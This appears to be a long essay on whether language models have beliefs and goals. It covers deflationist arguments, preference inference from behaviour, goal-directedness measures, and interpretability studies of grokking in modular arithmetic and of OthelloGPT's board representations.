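Sceptics about AI minds often say we don't need to mention beliefs or desires, because matrix multiplication, the arithmetic inside the network, explains everything a language model writes. *Deflating Deflationism* sets two conditions for this kind of argument to work. The explanation without mental states must compete with the one that includes them, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better explanation.

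The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Neurons firing in a certain way can explain why someone reaches for a glass of water, but most people still think the person was thirsty. A sceptic who argues that a chatbot has no beliefs because arithmetic explains its output must either reject human beliefs on the same grounds or explain why the two cases differ.

Shevlin, who also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, supports this with a framework that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982, which describes information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level specifies what the system is for, the algorithmic level the steps it follows, and the implementational level the physical parts that carry them out. For example, our sense of temperature tells us whether our surroundings are too hot or too cold (computational) by comparing signals from warm-sensitive and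 cold-sensitive sensors (algorithmic), which are nerve cells in the skin (implementational). These descriptions complement each other. Shevlin places next-token prediction at the computational level and matrix multiplication at the algorithmic level, and argues that neither excludes a psychological description of the same system.

Explanations at the same level can still conflict. For example, pattern completion and belief tracking are competing accounts of the steps the network followed.

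Even when two explanations compete, the one with fewer mental states is preferable only if they are equally good in other ways. *Deflating Deflationism* objects that matrix multiplication is compatible with any output, so we cannot use it to predict what a model will do next. The hypothesis that a model understands other minds implies that it will also pass related tests. A sceptic can reply that models often fail when the test stories are altered, as the sceptic expected. But that expectation comes from the hypothesis that the model matches shallow patterns, not from the fact that it multiplies matrices, since a network that understood other minds would do that too.

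This makes shallow pattern matching a much better sceptical hypothesis, because it can fail a test. *Deflating Deflationism* uses the analogy of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers. Language models have behaved like this with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" They gave the standard answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when the riddle said that the surgeon was a man.

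But people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that they cannot reason. Such a failure should lower our confidence that a model has an ability, but how much depends on whether the model also fails on less familiar material.

Other sceptics argue that a model cannot have mental states at all because it has the wrong history. Bender and colleagues, for example, argued in 2021 that text from a language model cannot express an intention to communicate, because the model's training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that a network may well learn to represent what people intend, especially when developers train it to please human raters.

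Hussain and colleagues test the inference from a simple training goal to a simple mind by applying it to people. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, so by the same logic humans are "just next-child producers". The comparison is meant as a joke, but it is a fair test, because a simple goal did produce complicated minds at least once. They acknowledge that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than online text and better at producing cognition, and they don't claim to have shown that language models think.

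### Reports and roles

The sceptic's reasoning works better against chatbots' statements about themselves, since chatbots could have learned to talk about feelings and wishes from human writing. Shevlin argues that this explanation does compete with the model's own account, because it concerns what caused the words. For instance, when Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business, Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A chatbot that types "I want to win" during a chess game therefore gives us little evidence that it does, and its moves are better evidence, as long as it isn't just copying famous games.

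The kind of mental state also matters. Shevlin calls a concept "deep" if it depends on a particular mechanism and "shallow" if it depends mainly on what a system does. Nausea is deep because it involves specific bodily processes. Belief and desire are shallower, so a program's unusual mechanism is a weaker reason to deny that it wants to win than to deny that it feels nausea.

In a 2023 article, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested a more cautious way to use the intentional stance, which is to think of a chatbot as playing a role. We can predict what Hamlet will do from his beliefs and desires without supposing that anyone called Hamlet has them. Similarly, we can expect a chatbot to behave like a helpful assistant without supposing that the network wants to help.

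Shevlin objects that a stage character is predictable because a real actor or playwright has intentions, and it is unclear what takes the actor's place in a network. One answer is that the network combines patterns from human writing. Shevlin finds this less convincing for current assistants, which keep a stable character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other programs. I think this stability shows that something well organised must keep the role consistent, but not that it resembles an actor's intentions.

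*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives another reason for caution. We may know neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model. We can usually guess an animal's goal, because most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate. So if a dog creeps towards an unattended plate, we can infer what it believes about the food. A chess program is an easy case because we already know what its designers built it to do.

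### Five ways to explain the same moves

We might hope to find a system's unknown goal by looking for the simplest explanation of its behaviour. Researchers do something similar in inverse reinforcement learning. They observe what a person or machine does and infer a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's 2000 remark that a reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a list of what to do in each situation.

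That works if we already know how the system turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if we don't. They call the complete set of a person's actions in every situation the policy, π. They explain it by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits perfectly if

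p(R) = π

Applied to a chess program that plays well but not perfectly, at least five such explanations fit every move.

| Explanation | What the program wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To win | It looks a few moves ahead and makes some mistakes |
| Indifferent | Nothing | It makes the moves in π whatever it wants |
| Greedy | To make exactly the moves in π | It picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
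| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly the moves in π | It picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | To lose | It plans as the sensible program would if it wanted the opposite |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations are degenerate because they only restate the policy as goals. The greedy explanation assigns a reward of 1 to the move the program actually makes and 0 to any other, so picking the highest reward always gives the program's move.

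Armstrong and Mindermann showed that all three are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Suppose the shortest program that produces π is 100,000 bits long. We can turn any planner and reward that fit into a program for π by adding instructions to run the planner on the reward. If those instructions take 300 bits, no explanation that fits can be shorter than 99,700 bits. We can also build each degenerate explanation from π with a few extra instructions. If these also take 300 bits, the degenerate explanations are at most 100,300 bits long, so the sensible one can be at most 600 bits shorter.

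They also conjectured that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, at least for people, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so a sensible explanation contains judgements that we cannot infer from the behaviour.

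If the conjecture is right, a researcher who always chose the shortest explanation would conclude that people want nothing, or that they want to do exactly what they do. The reversed explanation is worse, because anyone who used it to help the chess program would help it lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue it. Behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions.

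### Does the argument prove too much?

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that their argument would also rule out using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws. We could instead suppose that the universe began empty and its only law is a list of everything that happens. This degenerate theory is also only slightly longer than the shortest description of events, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

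The reply also identifies a gap in the support for the conjecture. Human biases are complex, so a sensible explanation is long, but the policy π that those biases produce is complex too. If a brain combines goals with a way of planning, the shortest program for its behaviour may contain those two parts. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they would have to contain it to produce π.

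I think the reply succeeds against the conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann supported only with informal arguments. It is weaker against the reversed explanation, which is the sensible one with two minus signs added. If every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, and the minus signs take ten bits, the reversed explanation is about a thousand times less probable. But which explanation needs the minus signs depends on the language. Many engineers write programs that minimise a loss, and in a language built around losses, the explanation in which the program wants to win could be the one that needs them.

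The comparison with physics also fails when we want to do more than predict. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post about the result, points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either one. But someone who wants to help a player needs to know which goal the player has, even if two goals predict the same moves.

Looking inside the program can rule out some of the five explanations. Suppose we find a part that scores each position, and we change it to reward capturing pawns. If the program starts chasing pawns, the indifferent explanation is wrong, since it implies that the program would play the same moves whatever it wanted. This test doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, because we can add two minus signs to the new goal as well. To reject that explanation, we have to assume that a system usually gets more of what it wants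 than it would by acting at random. This assumption is very reasonable, but it isn't a preference for simplicity.

### Measuring how much a goal helps

Dennett's idea also suggests a measurement. We can compare how well we predict a system when we assume that it has a certain goal with how well we do by guessing. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call the improvement maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision, we can write it as

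MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, a is the action the system takes, and p_β(a) is the probability that an imaginary agent pursuing the goal would take that action. β sets how reliably that agent picks the better action, so even a clumsy system can get a positive score. For a series of decisions, we add up the improvements.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese a probability of 0.8 and scores −0.50 on average, while guessing scores −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

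MacDermott and colleagues also tested agents in a small simulated world with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew them towards the cliff. The best possible agent scored 37.8 for the task's goal. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the best agent's score fell to 16.8, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. They also used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour. With this method the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked like pursuit of those squares alone.

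Two features of MEG correspond to explanations in the chess table. A system that reliably avoids a goal scores as high as one that reliably reaches it, so MEG cannot distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose. And if we allow goals about the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, as in the greedy explanation. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the second problem by choosing goals about outcomes, and they advise against measuring a language model's goals by the text it writes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. I think that is too strong, because although someone has to choose the possible goals and actions, the score is objective once they have.

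The newest study looks at a language model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square on a grid, one step at a time. The model took the best available step 97.3 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was aiming for the goal. But when the researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. They suspect it had learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

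A wrong step might still make sense if the model was mistaken about where things were. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activity before it began reasoning. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's steps were the best ones according to this map, including 57.9 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from the lack of a goal.

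This evidence for beliefs is limited. The real grid predicted about 87 per cent of the model's steps, slightly more than the decoded map of its supposed beliefs did. A wrong map will also agree with some wrong steps by chance. When the researchers copied in activity from grids with a different goal or model position, the model's choices changed only if the activity was copied into every layer at once. The probe found information about the grid, but we don't yet know whether the model used it in the form the probe decoded.

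### When the two kinds of simplicity compete

Suppose two chess programs play an endgame with seven pieces on the board. One looks ahead and scores the positions it might reach. The other looks up the best move in a table, since programmers have worked out complete tables for positions with so few pieces. "It wants to win" predicts both programs' moves well and is much shorter than a description of either mechanism. The table also counts against Fodor's argument, because we can predict its moves by assuming a desire even though it contains nothing like one.

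The short description "it wants to win" fits both a program that searches for its moves and one that looks them up, so it doesn't belong above or below either mechanism. We can use it to predict the program's moves with little effort, but not to determine which mechanism produces them.

The two kinds of simplicity compete only if someone uses "it wants to win" as a claim about the mechanism, for example that the program represents how close it is to winning and chooses its moves accordingly. We can test that claim against the lookup table by adding an eighth piece. A program that searches for its moves will keep playing, while one that relies on the table will find no entry. "It knows what Anna believes" may likewise be the quickest way to predict the chatbot's answer about the keys, even if the network only completes a familiar pattern.

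## How do the measures rank memorising and generalising circuits?

Researchers know almost neuron by neuron how certain small networks add numbers, but nobody has traced how a chatbot works out where Anna will look for her keys, so the rival explanations of its answer are still guesses. During training, the small networks contain two circuits that give the same answers. One stores the sums in the training data, and the other applies a general method. Several measures rank the storing circuit higher, although most people would call storing answers the lower process.

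### A very late success

The two circuits explain a phenomenon that Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. For example, 10 + 5 is 3 modulo 12, as on a clock. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The researchers trained each network on some of the possible equations and tested it on the rest.

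In one run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. It showed little sign of solving the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to solve nearly all of them. Anyone who had stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

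The delay grows quickly as the training set shrinks. On one task, when the training set held about 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, removing another 1 per cent of the data increased the typical training time by 40 to 50 per cent. Some tasks never produced a jump. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the equations.

### Addition on a circle

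In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. It was a transformer with a single block, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters, and it added two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830.

The trained network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on five circles, each with its own frequency k, which is the number of turns it takes to place all 113 numbers. The angle of the number a is

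360° × k × a / 113

with whole turns left out. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency 14, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. The angles add up to 210.3°, which is the position of 37.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

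cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 100 + 50, this gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, the cosine of 210.3°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, and all others score less.

37 and 45 are hard to tell apart on the circle with frequency 14. Moving eight numbers along takes almost one full turn, so 45 is only 3.2° from 37 and scores 0.998. The other circles separate the two. If all five circles count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets 1.4.

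Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm with ablations, which remove part of a network's activity to see what changes. This gave stronger evidence than a successful probe would have. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance. Removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent, so these had only been adding noise. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

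### Two circuits behind the same answers

After identifying the five frequencies that mattered, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on them at each stage of training. In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the sums. From then until about pass 9,400, it kept getting the training sums right and new sums wrong, but its correct answers depended more and more on the five frequencies. Over the next 4,600 passes, it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums jumped only then.

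This is a problem for anyone who uses Morgan's canon to deny that a higher process exists. Suppose a psychologist tests the network after 8,000 passes. The network solves the sums from its training set and fails on the rest, so stored answers are enough to explain its behaviour. The psychologist would conclude that the network has no general method, but one is largely in place and already contributes to the correct answers.

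Looking inside after 8,000 passes might not have helped much either, because nobody would yet have known which five frequencies to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

### The cost of remembering

The stored answers were already correct for every training sum, so it is not obvious why training replaced them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an explanation based on weight decay, the pressure towards small parameters. Training with weight decay minimises

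total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even after a circuit gets every answer right, larger parameters can lower the prediction loss by making the answers more confident. The more efficient of two circuits reaches the same confidence with a smaller weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters.

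A memorising circuit has to change whenever a sum is added to the training set, so the weight norm it needs grows with the number of examples. A general method already gives the right answer to the new sum, so the norm it needs stays the same. Suppose the general method needs a weight norm of 20, while memorising needs 10 for 500 examples and 30 for 4,000. The penalty is 200α for the general method at either size, while for memorising it is 50α at 500 examples and 450α at 4,000. The two penalties are equal at a critical data size somewhere between 500 and 4,000 examples.

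To check this, Varma and colleagues trained networks that relied on only one of the circuits. Some learned random answers, which they could only memorise. Others trained on enough real sums to rely almost entirely on trigonometry. The weight norm needed for a given confidence rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks but not in the others. The norm varied considerably between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller one than the networks that used trigonometry.

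The theory also predicted something that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising again becomes the more efficient option, and the network should return to it. They called this ungrokking and tested it by training networks on all the sums until every answer was right, then continuing with only a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the omitted sums fell to almost zero. This threshold was the same whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts, because α multiplies the penalty on both circuits.

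Ungrokking is striking because every example left in the later training was a correct sum that the general method still solved.

Near the critical size, networks sometimes ended up with a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six finished with intermediate accuracy on new sums, including one that reached 83 per cent.

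### Ranking the two circuits

Description length gives the clearest result. A table of all the sums has 12,769 entries, and each needs log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, to record one of 113 answers. The whole table takes about 87,000 bits, and the part that covers the training sums takes about 26,000. The rule can be written in a common programming language as (a+b)%113, which is nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits a character.

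The network's own method takes slightly longer to write than the rule. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) expresses it with complex numbers. If we represent x by e^(2πiqx/113), where q is the frequency, multiplying the representations of two numbers adds their angles. A program that does this for all five frequencies and picks the best answer needs about 120 characters, or 960 bits. The gap between this and 87,000 bits is much larger than the gap between the two explanations of a chatbot's refusals, so changing the language is much less likely to reverse the order.

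| Measure | Memorising circuit | Generalising circuit | Which is lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | About 227,000, in the same network | About 227,000, in the same network | Neither |
| Description length | About 26,000 bits for the training sums, 87,000 for all sums | 72 bits for the rule, about 960 for the trigonometry | Generalising |
| Weight norm | Rises with the number of examples | Stays the same | Memorising below the critical size, generalising above it |
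| Number of representations | Up to one for each training sum | Ten directions for the sum, a cosine and a sine for each frequency | Generalising |
| Kinds of representation | Pairs of numbers with their answers | Angles of single numbers, and angles of sums | Memorising |
| Human likeness (closer is higher) | Similar to recalling times tables | Similar to adding hours on a clock, but with products of cosines | Depends on the level of detail |
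| Formal class | Finite table | Finite calculation | Neither, for a fixed modulus |
| Economy of prediction | An observer needs the list of stored sums | "It adds modulo 113" | Generalising |
| Order of appearance | First in Nanda and colleagues' network | Second | Memorising |

The measures can disagree even when each gives a definite answer. With 500 training sums, the table takes about 3,400 bits, so the trigonometric program is still much shorter. But 500 is well below the critical data size, so storing the answers should need a smaller weight norm than computing them. If Varma and colleagues are right, training with weight decay will then favour the memorising circuit, so weight norm would predict which circuit the network keeps and description length would not.

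The entries for representations assume we count a stored sum as one representation and a cosine as another. Researchers have traced the ten directions but have not divided the memorising circuit into features, so the count for that circuit is an upper estimate. As with chatbots, the result also depends on whether we count individual representations or kinds of representation.

The ranking by formal class depends on how the numbers are written, because the class reflects how each method's circuit grows with the modulus. If the numbers are written as digits, circuits of a fixed depth can apply the rule with a modest number of gates, while a table needs about a hundred times as many entries for each extra digit in the modulus. The rule then belongs to a lower class than the table. If each number is a single symbol, as in these experiments, the table grows only with the square of the number of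 symbols, and both methods belong to AC⁰.

### Size, speed and compression

Although the two circuits have the same parameter count, the size of a network affects which one develops first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. They found that the networks could store about 0.785 bits of random information per parameter. At that rate, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied could hold about 178,000 bits, twice as many as the full table of sums contains.

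In Song and Ye's experiments, networks with more than enough capacity to memorise their training set still generalised without delay, because they found the general method before they had time to memorise. Song and Ye had expected the delay, known as grokking, to appear once a network was large enough to memorise the set. Memorising took about 37 passes through the data when the answers filled a tenth of a network's capacity, but about 3,100 when they filled half. Larger networks memorised the same data faster, so they got the training equations right before they found the general method.

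The memorising and generalising circuits can therefore appear in one order in a large transformer and the reverse order in a small one, even on the same task. Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that, for primes above about 168, no size of network would consistently grok. They then tested 197 and 199, and no size showed a delay in all ten runs.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured the complexity of the whole network at each stage of training. They simplified the network as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. In networks that learned to generalise, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks began to solve new problems. In networks trained without any pressure towards simplicity, the compressed size stayed large and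 the networks never generalised.

This supports the ranking by description length, but that length is hard to measure. Compressing the parameters directly gave an almost flat line, because most of the file was random detail left over from training. Weight norm was not a reliable substitute, since small parameters can still store a lot of information in their fine digits. The compressed size also covers the whole network, so some of the fall comes from losing the memorised answers. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports a similar fall in several measures of complexity, but presents the link with generalisation as a hypothesis.

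### Grokking without weight decay

The explanation based on weight norm has a gap, because the run on division modulo 97 used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has another bias with a similar effect, which adds to that of weight decay when both are present.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, instead attribute the delay to how a network can keep lowering its loss once it gets every training example right. It can do this just by multiplying all its scores by a larger number, which makes its answers more confident without changing them and crowds out changes that would help with new sums. Eventually the scores differ so much that the computer rounds the smaller ones away. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding one ten-millionth to 1 can leave exactly 1. The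 loss then becomes zero for many examples, and learning stops.

The researchers tested both parts of this account. When they replaced the step that turns scores into probabilities with one less prone to rounding errors, networks grokked without weight decay, even though their weight norm rose substantially. When the researchers blocked changes that only rescaled the scores, networks generalised without the delay.

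Grokking therefore does not require a smaller weight norm. The two accounts are partly compatible, since weight decay also limits how far the scores can grow, but they have different consequences for the canon. If training always favoured a low weight norm, we would have a general reason to expect the circuit that ranks lower on that measure. Given Prieto and colleagues' results, that reason applies only to networks trained with weight decay or something similar.

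Theoretical work supports a role for weight decay when it is used. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, divide grokking in a two-layer network into memorisation and two later stages, in which weight decay removes leftover noise and sharpens the frequencies. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models as simple as linear regression.

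### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn more than one generalising algorithm. One, which they call the Clock, places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. Another, the Pizza, also places the numbers on circles but starts by finding the point halfway between their positions.

A clock face shows how this works. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies between the centre and 2, and 1 + 3 is 4. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies between the centre and 8, directly opposite 2, and 7 + 9 is also 4 on a clock. Any two numbers that add up to 4 on a clock have their midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on.

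The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. For a right answer c = a + b, the two methods give these scores on a circle where neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart:

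Clock: 1

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|

The Pizza's score falls to 0 as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify which algorithm a network had learned. In one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, while the Clock formula explained 75 per cent.

The measures rank these two algorithms differently as well:

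- The Clock has the shorter formula, so it is lower by description length.
- The Clock also needed fewer circles. With only three, one Clock network still got every sum right, while one Pizza network got 91.4 per cent.
- The Pizza uses simpler operations. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the input, while the Pizza needs only sums and absolute values. For numbers written in binary, absolute value is in AC⁰ but multiplication is not.
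- The Clock is closer to something people do, so it is higher by human likeness.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Strong attention favoured the Clock, because attention makes multiplication easy, while weak attention and wider layers favoured the Pizza. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Chance also matters, at least for which frequencies a network uses. He and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, the random starting values determine which of the competing frequencies dominates each neuron.

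Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their strict test for arranging numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

Later researchers doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of a method related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

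The circles narrow down the answer in a similar way. For 100 + 50, the circle with frequency 14 gives high scores to 37 and to numbers a few steps of eight away, such as 29 and 45, and the other circles rule out the wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues found that this description fitted all the architectures they trained, and that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that the networks compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

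At this level of detail, there is only one algorithm, so there is nothing to rank. At the level of individual operations there are two, and the measures rank them differently. Human likeness also depended on the level of detail, but here even complete knowledge of the networks doesn't settle which level to use.

### From sums to language

These experiments are useful because modular addition is so unlike ordinary language. Researchers can check all 12,769 sums, they know the correct rule, and the network has only one task. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small transformer, and they point out that larger models use more circuits, and larger ones, for much harder tasks.

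*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) gives some evidence of grokking in a full-size language model. The researchers studied ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which means that each block contains many small sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. Performance on related test questions often improved only later, at different times for different kinds of material. Meanwhile, the routes that different passages took through the model became more alike, which could mean that the model was reusing the same processes for more of its data.

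"Memorised" means something weaker in this study than in the arithmetic experiments. OLMoE saw most of its training text only about once, so its loss could be low on a passage it had not yet reached. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such low loss reflects combinations of things already learned, which earlier studies might have counted as generalisation. They also did not identify a memorising circuit and a generalising one, so the measures cannot yet be used to rank such circuits in this model.

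Some facts also follow no general rule, so a network can't work out a country's capital from other capitals the way it can work out 100 + 50 from other sums. Whether memorising is less efficient than generalising depends on whether the data follow a rule and how many examples of that rule they include.

For the question about Anna's keys, the efficiency argument is strongest against the idea that a chatbot has stored each story separately. The training text contains a vast number of stories about what people know, and a general process, unlike storage, wouldn't need larger parameters for each new one. The argument is weaker against a sceptic who says that the chatbot completes familiar patterns, because a pattern can also cover stories the chatbot has never seen. In explaining the sudden jump in arithmetic, Varma and colleagues assume that no circuits lie between memorising and full generalisation.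 Completing familiar patterns lies between the two, and nobody has measured whether it needs larger or smaller parameters than keeping track of what Anna believes.

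## Do the measures agree on other behaviours, and can they be combined?

A network trained on the board game Othello seems to lie between memorising and full generalisation, since it tracks the board but apparently uses a great many local rules to do so. Researchers have also traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. The measures disagree about both networks, and for Claude's addition, a majority vote among three of them ranks the explanations in a cycle.

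### A network that never saw the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight blocks on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the names of the squares in the order of play, such as E6, without the board or the rules. The move it ranked most probable was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one without the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent,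 so stored games cannot explain its success.

The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network, but nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. When they altered the activity until the probe read a white disc as black, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

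The linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled the discs as black or white. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the network represents each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed direction in the activity stands for black. Linear probes work well when the squares are labelled mine, yours or empty. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that this linear representation influences which moves the network predicts.

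### One procedure or many local rules?

A network could update its record of the board with one general procedure or with many narrow ones. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on the same network, favours many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, although it does not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe a neuron that becomes active after a capturing move and changes the network's record of the trapped discs.

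The local rules are therefore not an alternative to a model of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The remaining dispute is about how the network carries out these steps.

The second step shows how much longer a list of local rules can be. If we count every square a player can move to, every direction and every possible length of a trapped row, there are 960 patterns that make a move legal. Each takes 12 bits to list (six for the square, three for the direction and three for the length), or 11,520 bits in total. A program that searches outwards from a square in all eight directions might need 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. Real local rules could take even more bits than the list, because any gaps or exceptions would need their own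 entries.

But the program is short because it can reuse the same instructions for every square. A transformer uses the same parameters at every point in the sequence of moves, but not at every square of the board, so it has to build even a uniform rule separately for each square. According to a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the local rules are plausibly close to the best this architecture can do. A language without loops would describe the network more faithfully, and in such a language the general procedure may not be shorter than the local rules. Another comment on that report compares the local rules to the memorising stage of grokking, which raises the possibility that longer training would replace them.

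### When a good map gives bad directions

The network's mistakes might help to decide between the two explanations. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. (Li and colleagues' much lower figure counts only the most probable move.) This increase would make sense if the network's rules had gaps that mattered more in late positions, but also if a general procedure was working from a slightly inaccurate board.

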